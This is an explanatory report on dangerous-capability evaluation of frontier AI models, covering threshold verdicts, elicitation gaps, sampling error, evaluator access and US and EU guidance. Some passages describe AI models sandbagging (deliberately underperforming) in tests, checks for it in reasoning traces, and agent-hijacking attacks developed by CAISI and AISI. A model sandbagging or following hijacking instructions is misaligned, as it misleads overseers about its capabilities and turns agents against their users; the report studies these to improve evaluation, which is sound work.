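A developer that treats a model as having crossed a threshold as a precaution no longer has to rule out that threshold, but it then has to rule out the next one. In July 2026, OpenAI treated the GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity and biology, which left open whether they were Critical. OpenAI concluded that they were not, because the two most capable models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, could not carry out autonomous end-to-end attacks on hardened targets in its tests. This conclusion infers a lack of capability from failed attempts, so it depends on assumptions about how well the tests elicited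 the models' capabilities.

Anthropic is in the same position with biological weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts that the model has CB-1 capabilities and concludes, "with some uncertainty", that it falls short of CB-2. As models get stronger, fewer experts can serve as a comparison, and it becomes harder to build a safe proxy for their work.

Precaution also has to be feasible. It worked for Opus 4 and GPT-5.3-Codex partly because both companies had already prepared the safeguards. At higher levels, precaution can mean suspending research or withholding a product, so a company has more to lose from a wrong "above" verdict and a stronger motive to find the evidence reassuring.

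Anthropic has moved part of its safety margin from the capability verdict to the safeguards. It sells the Mythos models to vetted customers and offers the same models to everyone as Fable, with stricter blocking. For Fable 5.1 it chose what it called a "wider safety margin" on cyber requests, knowing that its classifiers would block some harmless work. Two months later, in early testing of Fable 5.2, it recorded about 60% fewer cyber blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks. Anthropic claimed that the new safeguards were just as robust, Help Net Security reported. This margin protects against errors in the capability score only if the classifiers stop the people who would get the most out of the model, who will also be the best at getting around them.

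### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is the only one in its policy that includes a number, and in 2026 the best estimate came close to that number. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or if, for reasons that plausibly include automation, one year brings as much AI progress as the previous trend would have brought in two. For example, if effective compute had been growing ninefold per year, it would have to grow 81-fold in a year.

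METR estimated a rate 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which includes the threshold of 2. If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 40% chance that the true figure is above the threshold, so sampling error alone would leave the verdict uncertain.

The systematic errors are about as large. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses the latest public model, but the recent speed-up is clearest in models that Anthropic has not released. In his earlier post on METR's study, Mowshowitz noted that including the newest internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Anthropic's baseline is the fastest sustained progress without significant help from AI, while METR's is the rate of progress before October 2025. If AI was already speeding up research before that date, the increase over Anthropic's baseline is larger than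 1.9.

The threshold also requires that automation be a plausible cause of the doubling. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* adds that employees with access to the most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Self-reports are weak evidence about the rate of progress. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity need not double the pace of progress, and a twelvefold gain alongside a 1.9-fold speed-up suggests the same, unless the employees overrated themselves.

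Anthropic revised the threshold's definition while these measurements were going on. Since July 2026, a model does not cross the threshold if AI has merely offset a slowdown in research from other causes. If AI doubled the pace of research while other difficulties halved it, progress would continue at the old rate, and the verdict would be "not crossed" however good the measurement. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and says this has proved difficult to define.

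In September Anthropic assessed the risk from Mythos 5.1 as low and said that the model's effect on its research was in line with current trends. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

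Four days later Anthropic stated in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November it told investors, in an amended prospectus for its planned share sale, that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that the two documents are compatible because the verdict in the card was about a single model, while the one in the prospectus was based on the company's overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

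The policy refers to a doubling that Anthropic may "observe or expect", so a forecast can decide the verdict before any test score does. This guards against both errors, because Anthropic does not have to wait for the lower end of an interval to pass 2 or for elicitation to be complete. A forecast is harder for outsiders to check, partly because of Anthropic's redactions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

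Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check and promised a report with the company's own analysis.

### Weak elicitation and missing explanations

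Outside critics have objected to how well the companies elicit capabilities and to how the companies turn scores into verdicts. Their best evidence on the first point comes from cases where two teams tested the same model. On part of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, Anthropic obtained a score of 0.21 from one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.24 from its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had previously obtained 0.51 from the older model, so the gap between the two teams' scores for that model was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

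In a more extreme case, GPT-4 Turbo scored 5% on the buffer overflow problems in Meta's test suite, and another team raised the score to 100% with a better scaffold and repeated attempts. Meta's conclusion that the models of the time lacked dangerous cyber abilities was probably correct, but its test did not support that conclusion because it missed nearly everything the model could do.

The scoring rule can have an equally large effect. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research ability, then recalculated the result to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. OpenAI and Anthropic were still giving models one attempt at such tasks. A researcher can run a model several times and keep the best result, so a single attempt understates how much the model could help a laboratory.

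These are selected examples, so they cannot show how large the gap usually is. METR compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear difference, so a company that uses a simple scaffold today is not necessarily getting poor results. Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to tell whether they are.

Developers don't always explain how their test results support their verdicts. In April 2025 OpenAI said that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but judged that o3 was still below its High capability threshold despite strong biology scores. It didn't say what score would have changed that judgment. Google reported results from six multiple-choice tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro without a human comparison, and concluded that the model did not yet consistently help with the hardest stages of making a weapon.

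Anthropic's cyber tests of Opus 4 had this problem and also used very small samples. The model solved one of three medium-difficulty network challenges, so the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 1% to 91%. On the three simulated networks, Anthropic reported only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three.

OpenAI has since answered part of the criticism by explaining its cyber cutoffs in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card. Anthropic, by contrast, argued in 2024 that predefined tests may miss new dangers or be stricter than the real threshold, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve them in advance. Mowshowitz objected in November 2026 that Anthropic had still not stated what result would lead it to conclude that a model had reached CB-2.

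Anthropic has a fair argument against a fixed list of tests, but it could still publish a cutoff for each round of testing before seeing the results. That would stop a company from changing the cutoff after a model had come close to it.

### Testing before and after safeguards

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, FAR.AI, 2025) argues that developers should test a model both before and after adding safeguards, because refusals can hide what the model knows. The first test estimates what someone could do after stealing the weights or getting past the refusals, and the second estimates what an ordinary user could do.

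They found that most companies reported results only with safeguards or only without them. OpenAI published both for o1. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5, without clearly defining the term, and gave no results with safeguards. Google's model card for Gemini 1.5 had only results with safeguards. Meta reported little beyond finding no "meaningful uplift" from Llama 3.1, and DeepSeek published no safety evaluation of R1.

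To show the difference, Bowen and colleagues tested four models on harmless-looking questions about chemistry that could be misused, then rewrote the questions as openly dangerous requests. The last column below is each model's accuracy on the original questions multiplied by the share of rewritten requests it accepted. This assumes that the model is equally accurate on the requests it accepts.

| Model | Accuracy on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests accepted | Dangerous requests answered correctly |
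|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% | 35–38% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% | Under about 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% | Under about 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% | Under about 7% |

Testing only the safeguarded models would make o1 look much like Gemini 1.5 Pro, but someone who removed the refusals would have a far more knowledgeable model in o1. Bowen and colleagues call the exercise a proof of concept. They had no versions without safeguards, so they used ordinary questions as a substitute, and answering multiple-choice chemistry questions is very different from making a weapon.

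Testing has improved at the two companies that now treat their models as dangerous by default. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to remove its refusals before releasing the weights, and Anthropic used a version of Opus 5.5 without safeguards in its 2026 comparison of bug-finding. Evaluators running such tests also need to check what else they changed in the model, because Taylor and colleagues found that training a model not to refuse can lower its other scores.

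### Grading the frameworks

The most systematic criticism is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI. It graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would have scored 54%.

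The companies were weakest on risk analysis and evaluation, the area that matters most for threshold verdicts. Even the combined best practice reached only 39% there, compared with 75% on governance. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Without a number for acceptable risk, nobody can say how wide a safety margin should be, because the margin depends on how often the developer is willing to be wrong. The companies instead used words such as "severe" and "acceptable", which let them reach different verdicts from the same score.

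SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear reason, and that outsiders could not tell a sensible correction from a retreat without a record of changes. Anthropic keeps a public record of its changes and the reasons for them, which is how outsiders know about the 1% rule and the sixfold buffer. Anthropic said it dropped them because nobody could predict the right buffer with confidence, but that uncertainty could equally support a larger buffer.

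The grades measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may test more or less thoroughly than its policy promises. SaferAI acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The highest grade, 34%, went to a policy that Anthropic has since replaced.

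## How safety institutes, independent evaluators and regulators treat the two errors

Government institutes and independent evaluators test many of the same models as the developers, but they usually report what a model could do and leave the threshold verdict to the developer. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, explains why. AISI thought the science was "too nascent" for outside tests to certify a model as safe, and said it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to elicit nearly as much capability as a well-motivated actor could.

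An institute can therefore publish a low score without claiming that it is an upper limit. A developer that cites the score to rule out a dangerous capability relies on an assumption about elicitation that the institute never made.

AISI hoped to get closer to verdicts by attaching a set of tests to each capability threshold and defining in advance which results would count as above it. Meanwhile, it was piloting three tiers of testing. The first is a few days of automated tests. If these produce a worrying result, researchers spend one or two weeks on tailored elicitation and some expert testing. A large jump in capability can justify several weeks of work with experts, sometimes including human trials.

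Under this system, a model gets stronger elicitation only if the tests with the weakest elicitation flag it. Suppose the automated tests flag 70% of models that have a dangerous capability, and the later tiers confirm it in 90% of those. The process then catches 63%, and even perfect later tiers could not raise that above 70%. AISI listed the reliability of the lighter tests, including their false negatives, as an open question.

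### How AISI runs an elicitation experiment

In July 2025, AISI summarised a protocol that it had written because its teams' elicitation methods were inconsistent. Researchers first establish a baseline set-up that any improvement has to beat, choose a specific type of analysis, and run a pilot study. Choosing the analysis early makes it harder to pick the best-looking comparison afterwards, and a pilot can show how much the scores vary.

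The researchers then change the prompts, tools or scaffold. Under the protocol, they fix egregious failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help. How far they should go depends on the threat. AISI distinguishes malicious actors by their skill at elicitation, knowledge of the field and computing resources. For an inexperienced actor, it has suggested taking prompts from recorded conversations with real novices. The resulting score should be lower than an expert's, because p* is lower for an inexperienced actor.

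To avoid selection bias, researchers keep some tasks out of this work. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), written by a group of ten members that includes the UK, the US and the EU, recommends a three-way split based on AISI's protocol:

- an exploratory set of about two to five tasks, for trying things by hand
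- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the tasks, for comparing prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, which the evaluators do not look at until they have finished tuning.

The Network calls tuning and reporting on the same data one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But if evaluators reserve 20% of a 100-task test for reporting, they have only 20 tasks to score. If a model solves two of them, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is 28%, compared with 16% if it solves 10 of 100. With a cutoff of 20%, the evaluators could rule the capability out using all 100 tasks but not using the 20. The Network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb and says that the absolute number of tasks usually matters more, so evaluators with a very large test don't need to use most of it for tuning.

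A small evaluation set also makes it hard to confirm that better elicitation helped. Suppose evaluators try the baseline and a new scaffold once on each of 20 tasks, and the new scaffold solves every task the baseline solves, plus some it missed. If the two were equally good, each task on which they differed would be as likely to favour one as the other. A two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.06 if the new scaffold solves five extra tasks and 0.03 if it solves six. The gain must therefore be at least 30 percentage points to be significant at the usual 5% level.

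When evaluators want to rule out a dangerous capability, they should not go back to the baseline scaffold just because a new scaffold's gain is small and not statistically significant. The new scaffold may still be better, and a real attacker would use it without waiting for statistical significance.

AISI's researchers report failed elicitation attempts as well as successful ones, mainly so that colleagues do not repeat the failures. The failures are also evidence about the size of the elicitation gap. If researchers have tried fifteen reasonable changes to a scaffold and none has helped, the remaining gap is probably smaller than if nobody has tried any.

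Elicitation can conflict with comparing models, which testing is also meant to do. The Network recommends scoring every model's answers the same way, but it lets evaluators adapt the prompts and settings to each model when they want to measure its best performance. AISI put comparison first when it chose a simple scaffold for its short cyber tasks.

### Repeated runs and related tasks

Evaluators also have to decide how often to repeat each task. AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect, can do this automatically. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a way of choosing the number. The evaluators draw 100 tasks at random, run each ten times, and use Miller's formula to find a number of attempts K at which

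average variance within tasks / K ≪ variance between the tasks' average scores

The symbol ≪ means "much smaller than". In the earlier example, where success probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance within tasks was 1/6 and the variance between them was 1/12. Ten attempts would reduce the left side to a fifth of the right, and 20 would reduce it to a tenth. Beyond that, writing new tasks would reduce sampling error more than adding attempts.

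AISI's *Science of Evaluations* page lists HiBayES, a method for analysing grouped results with hierarchical Bayesian modelling, and a statistical framework for assessing the AI models that grade answers.

AISI's reports on Mythos Preview and on token budgets treated elicitation gaps and sampling noise separately, and none gave an upper bound that allowed for both. Readers can calculate an interval from Mythos Preview's completed runs, but they can't adjust it for the elicitation gap because AISI said that more tokens would probably have helped without estimating by how much.

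*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that evaluators cannot tell from a pass rate alone whether a model can be engineered to solve more tasks. They can partly find out by reading the transcripts of failed attempts and judging which failures more work would fix.

### METR's three kinds of failure

METR (2024) built its elicitation guidelines around that judgement. The guidelines are meant to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further work, without requiring them to do all of it. Evaluators first give the model basic fine-tuning and good tools. They then sort its failures on a development set into three kinds and run the final test on separate tasks.

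| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A bug cuts off part of the instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Tradeoff | The model checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it, or leave it after a reasonable attempt to fix it in development |

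METR's description of a spurious habit is close to that of a systematic error, because the same mistake recurs and mostly goes in one direction. A model that always underestimates how hard a task is probably needs only a little training or a better prompt. If a model overestimates the tokens it needs on some tasks and underestimates them on others, METR classes the failure as real, since no simple correction would help.

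How evaluators treat spurious failures can decide a verdict. In the earlier example, a model solved 10 of 100 tasks on a test with a 20% cutoff. If 12 of its failures were spurious, counting them all as successes would raise its score to 22%. This is probably too generous, because a corrected run may still fail later for another reason. In METR's earlier review of GPT-4o, four of ten failed attempts succeeded after METR corrected a mistake. At that rate, about five of the 12 would succeed, for a score of about 15%. But the 95% interval for that rate is 12% to 74%, so the corrected score could be between about 11% and 19%, before allowing for sampling error in the original test.

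Evaluators could keep a score low by choosing which attempts to exclude or rerun. METR therefore wants a third party to check the transcripts, and treats a significantly lower score after exclusions or reruns as evidence of gaming. It also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model, such as GPT-4, and possibly on a password-locked one.

At the end, the evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve performance dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough. METR wants others to check both declarations later, by having another team try to beat the score and by comparing the projected performance with what the model eventually achieves. These checks would give developers the data on elicitation gaps that they lack when they set a margin. However, METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned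 guesses only".

### From a score to a margin

METR published the guidelines with an example protocol for testing whether a model could cause severe harm autonomously. The protocol uses public tasks for development and private tasks for the final test. Each attempt gets a compute budget of at least twice what a person would be paid for the work. For an eight-hour task at a hypothetical wage of $100 an hour, that is at least $1,600.

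Under METR's rule for sampling error, if a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a threshold but the 95% interval includes the threshold, the evaluators either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above it. They can keep rerunning the tasks until the whole interval is below the threshold, provided they correct for stopping early. Without the correction, a model exactly at the threshold has a 2.5% chance of passing the first check, but about a 7% chance of passing at least one of five equally spaced checks.

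The protocol's score was a forerunner of METR's later time horizon. It divides tasks into seven levels, each with tasks four times as long as the last, from a few minutes to more than a month of full-time work. The evaluators average the success rates within each level and add up the averages to get L. The horizon in hours is then

H = 4^L / 60

If an agent succeeds at 100%, 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of tasks on the first five levels and none on the last two, its L is 3.34 and its horizon is 1.7 hours. Adding 0.5 to L always doubles the horizon. Better elicitation could do this by, for example, raising the success rate by 25 percentage points on each of two levels.

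Evaluators apply METR's safety margin after this calculation. They adjust the score to account for possible gains from later elicitation and any planned increase in training compute, then compare the result with the threshold. The size of the adjustment depends on the decision being made, such as whether to publish the model's weights.

METR wasn't ready to defend a full set of thresholds, but as a very conservative starting point it suggested that a model with a horizon below one hour was unlikely to pose more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, even after a fourfold increase in effective compute. A model measured at 30 minutes would reach the one-hour limit if better elicitation doubled its horizon.

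### The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report

METR applied several of these ideas in November 2025, when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered two dangers: AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, and AI that acquires and defends the resources to operate independently of people. It wanted an upper bound on the capabilities of models OpenAI might develop over the next six months, so estimating the current model's time horizon was only the first step.

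That horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. METR then looked for reasons the estimate might be much too low.

| Check | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count cheating as success | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Use OpenAI's Codex scaffold | Under 1 hour, on a slightly different set of tasks |

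METR also allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget up to then, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. If the first two corrections multiply, they raise the estimate to about 4 hours 55 minutes, which is still inside the original interval. So none of the errors METR tested was larger than the sampling error. The scaffold check is weaker evidence than it looks, because the poor result with Codex shows only that this scaffold did not help.

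METR couldn't test for sandbagging in the same way. It read the model's reasoning traces, the text the model writes while working through a task, and found no sign of deliberate underperformance. METR thought the model probably couldn't mislead it significantly without leaving evidence, but called its evidence for this weak.

METR relied partly on assurances from OpenAI. The company stated that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities, had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any elicitation techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify these statements, but it listed them in a table so readers can see which assumptions its conclusion depends on. The third assurance covers only techniques that OpenAI already knew about. OpenAI's communications and legal teams also had to approve the report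 before publication.

To extend the result to future models, METR used a bootstrap to estimate the current horizon and the past rate of growth together. It then projected each resampled trend forward, allowing for the possibility that OpenAI had already had an equally capable model internally for some time. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed most extrapolations would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too low for either danger.

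The projection is about five times the measured horizon, but that margin is for progress, with no separate allowance for weak elicitation. If a better scaffold had doubled the horizon throughout, the projected figure would have been nearly 27 hours, above METR's 20-hour limit. METR also argued that agents usually do worse in messy real-world work than on its tasks, so the benchmark already overstates the danger. If so, this proxy error would offset part of any elicitation gap, but METR did not estimate how much.

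Later results suggest the upper bound was less extreme than it sounds. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes, although Barry's corrections would lower that figure. Anthropic's result does not contradict the projection, which covered only OpenAI's models and assumed no break in the trend.

### What limited access leaves out

METR had to rely on OpenAI's word because an outside evaluator usually sees less of a model than its developer does. Its elicitation gap then has an additional component:

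outside evaluator's gap = developer's gap + performance lost through limited access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides evaluators' access to a model into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators can send prompts and read the output. They may also get a helpful-only version or be able to switch off the filters that block dangerous requests. Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal state and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluators' own data. White-box access gives full access to the internals and more control over fine-tuning.

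Evaluators without a helpful-only version of the model may mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. If they have to wait for the public release, rate limits may also leave them with too few attempts for a statistically useful result.

Evaluators who cannot fine-tune a model cannot use the method that Taylor and colleagues' blue team used to catch the sandbagging model Cedar. Charnock and colleagues also note that intervening directly in a model's internal activity can reveal capabilities that prompting misses entirely.

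Evaluators are often limited most by time. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build tailored scaffolds or rerun failed tests. METR's quick work on a scaffold for o1-preview was an exception.

Better access can reduce sampling error too. On a multiple-choice question, a model might give the right answer 70% of the time. An evaluator who sees one answer records a pass or a failure, but one who can see the model's probabilities can record 70% directly. This removes the variance within the question, though not the variance between questions. Seeing the probabilities is much less useful for long tasks, where success depends on a sequence of actions.

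Evaluators with deeper access could leak trade secrets or ways around the safeguards, and supervising them takes up developers' staff time. A longer test can also delay a release, and the model may change so much in the meantime that the results no longer apply to the released version. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of the security risk with methods common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reviews. They recommend black-box access for minor updates, grey-box access for large capability gains, and white-box access for step changes or when the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

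### Voluntary guidance in the United States

US guidance on both errors is voluntary and comes from NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST invited comments on a draft guide, AI 800-2, until 31 March 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) lists the draft's three stages as choosing objectives and tests, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the draft covers elicitation under the name "performance optimisation".

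NIST is more specific about sampling error. Keller and colleagues argue that evaluators should use an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. Their model does not estimate what better elicitation would add to a score.

A CAISI experiment on agent hijacking, in which an attacker tricks an AI agent into following the attacker's instructions, shows how much elicitation can matter. An upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI and AISI then developed new attacks for that model on a random subset of tasks and tried them on held-out tasks. NIST reported that the success rate rose sharply, and the held-out tasks showed that the new attacks were not merely tuned to the tasks used in development. The experiment measured resistance to attack rather than dangerous capabilities, but the problem was the same, because the first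 result reflected the limits of the evaluators' methods.

The International Network's guidance covers both errors but is also only advice. It recommends making several attempts per task, calculating how many tasks are needed, and reporting results with uncertainty intervals. Its scope excludes how to interpret those results and most of the problems specific to testing agents. Evaluators who follow it closely therefore still have no rule for deciding, from a score, an interval and an elicitation record, whether a model has crossed a threshold.

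### The European Code of Practice

The EU has gone further towards regulation with its AI Act, which legally requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose systemic risks and to reduce those risks. Companies can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and use it to show that they comply with the Act.

Appendix 3 of the Code's safety and security chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate "internal validity, external validity, and reproducibility", as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means that a result does not come from flaws in the test, so a low score caused by a broken scaffold would fail this requirement. External validity means that the result holds outside the test. Reproducibility protects somewhat against chance results but not against weak elicitation, because a second team using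 the same poor scaffold will get the same low score. The appendix therefore also asks for state-of-the-art elicitation that minimises the risk of underestimating a model.

The Code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues report that the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. That is about four times as long as AISI and Apollo had with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

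The Code is less specific about the kind of access. "Appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", which Charnock and colleagues match to black-box, grey-box and white-box access respectively. On their reading, a signatory could meet the "best practice" standard without letting outside evaluators fine-tune the model. Evaluators could then have the full 20 days and enough attempts for a narrow confidence interval, but still depend on the developer to find out what capabilities fine-tuning would recover.
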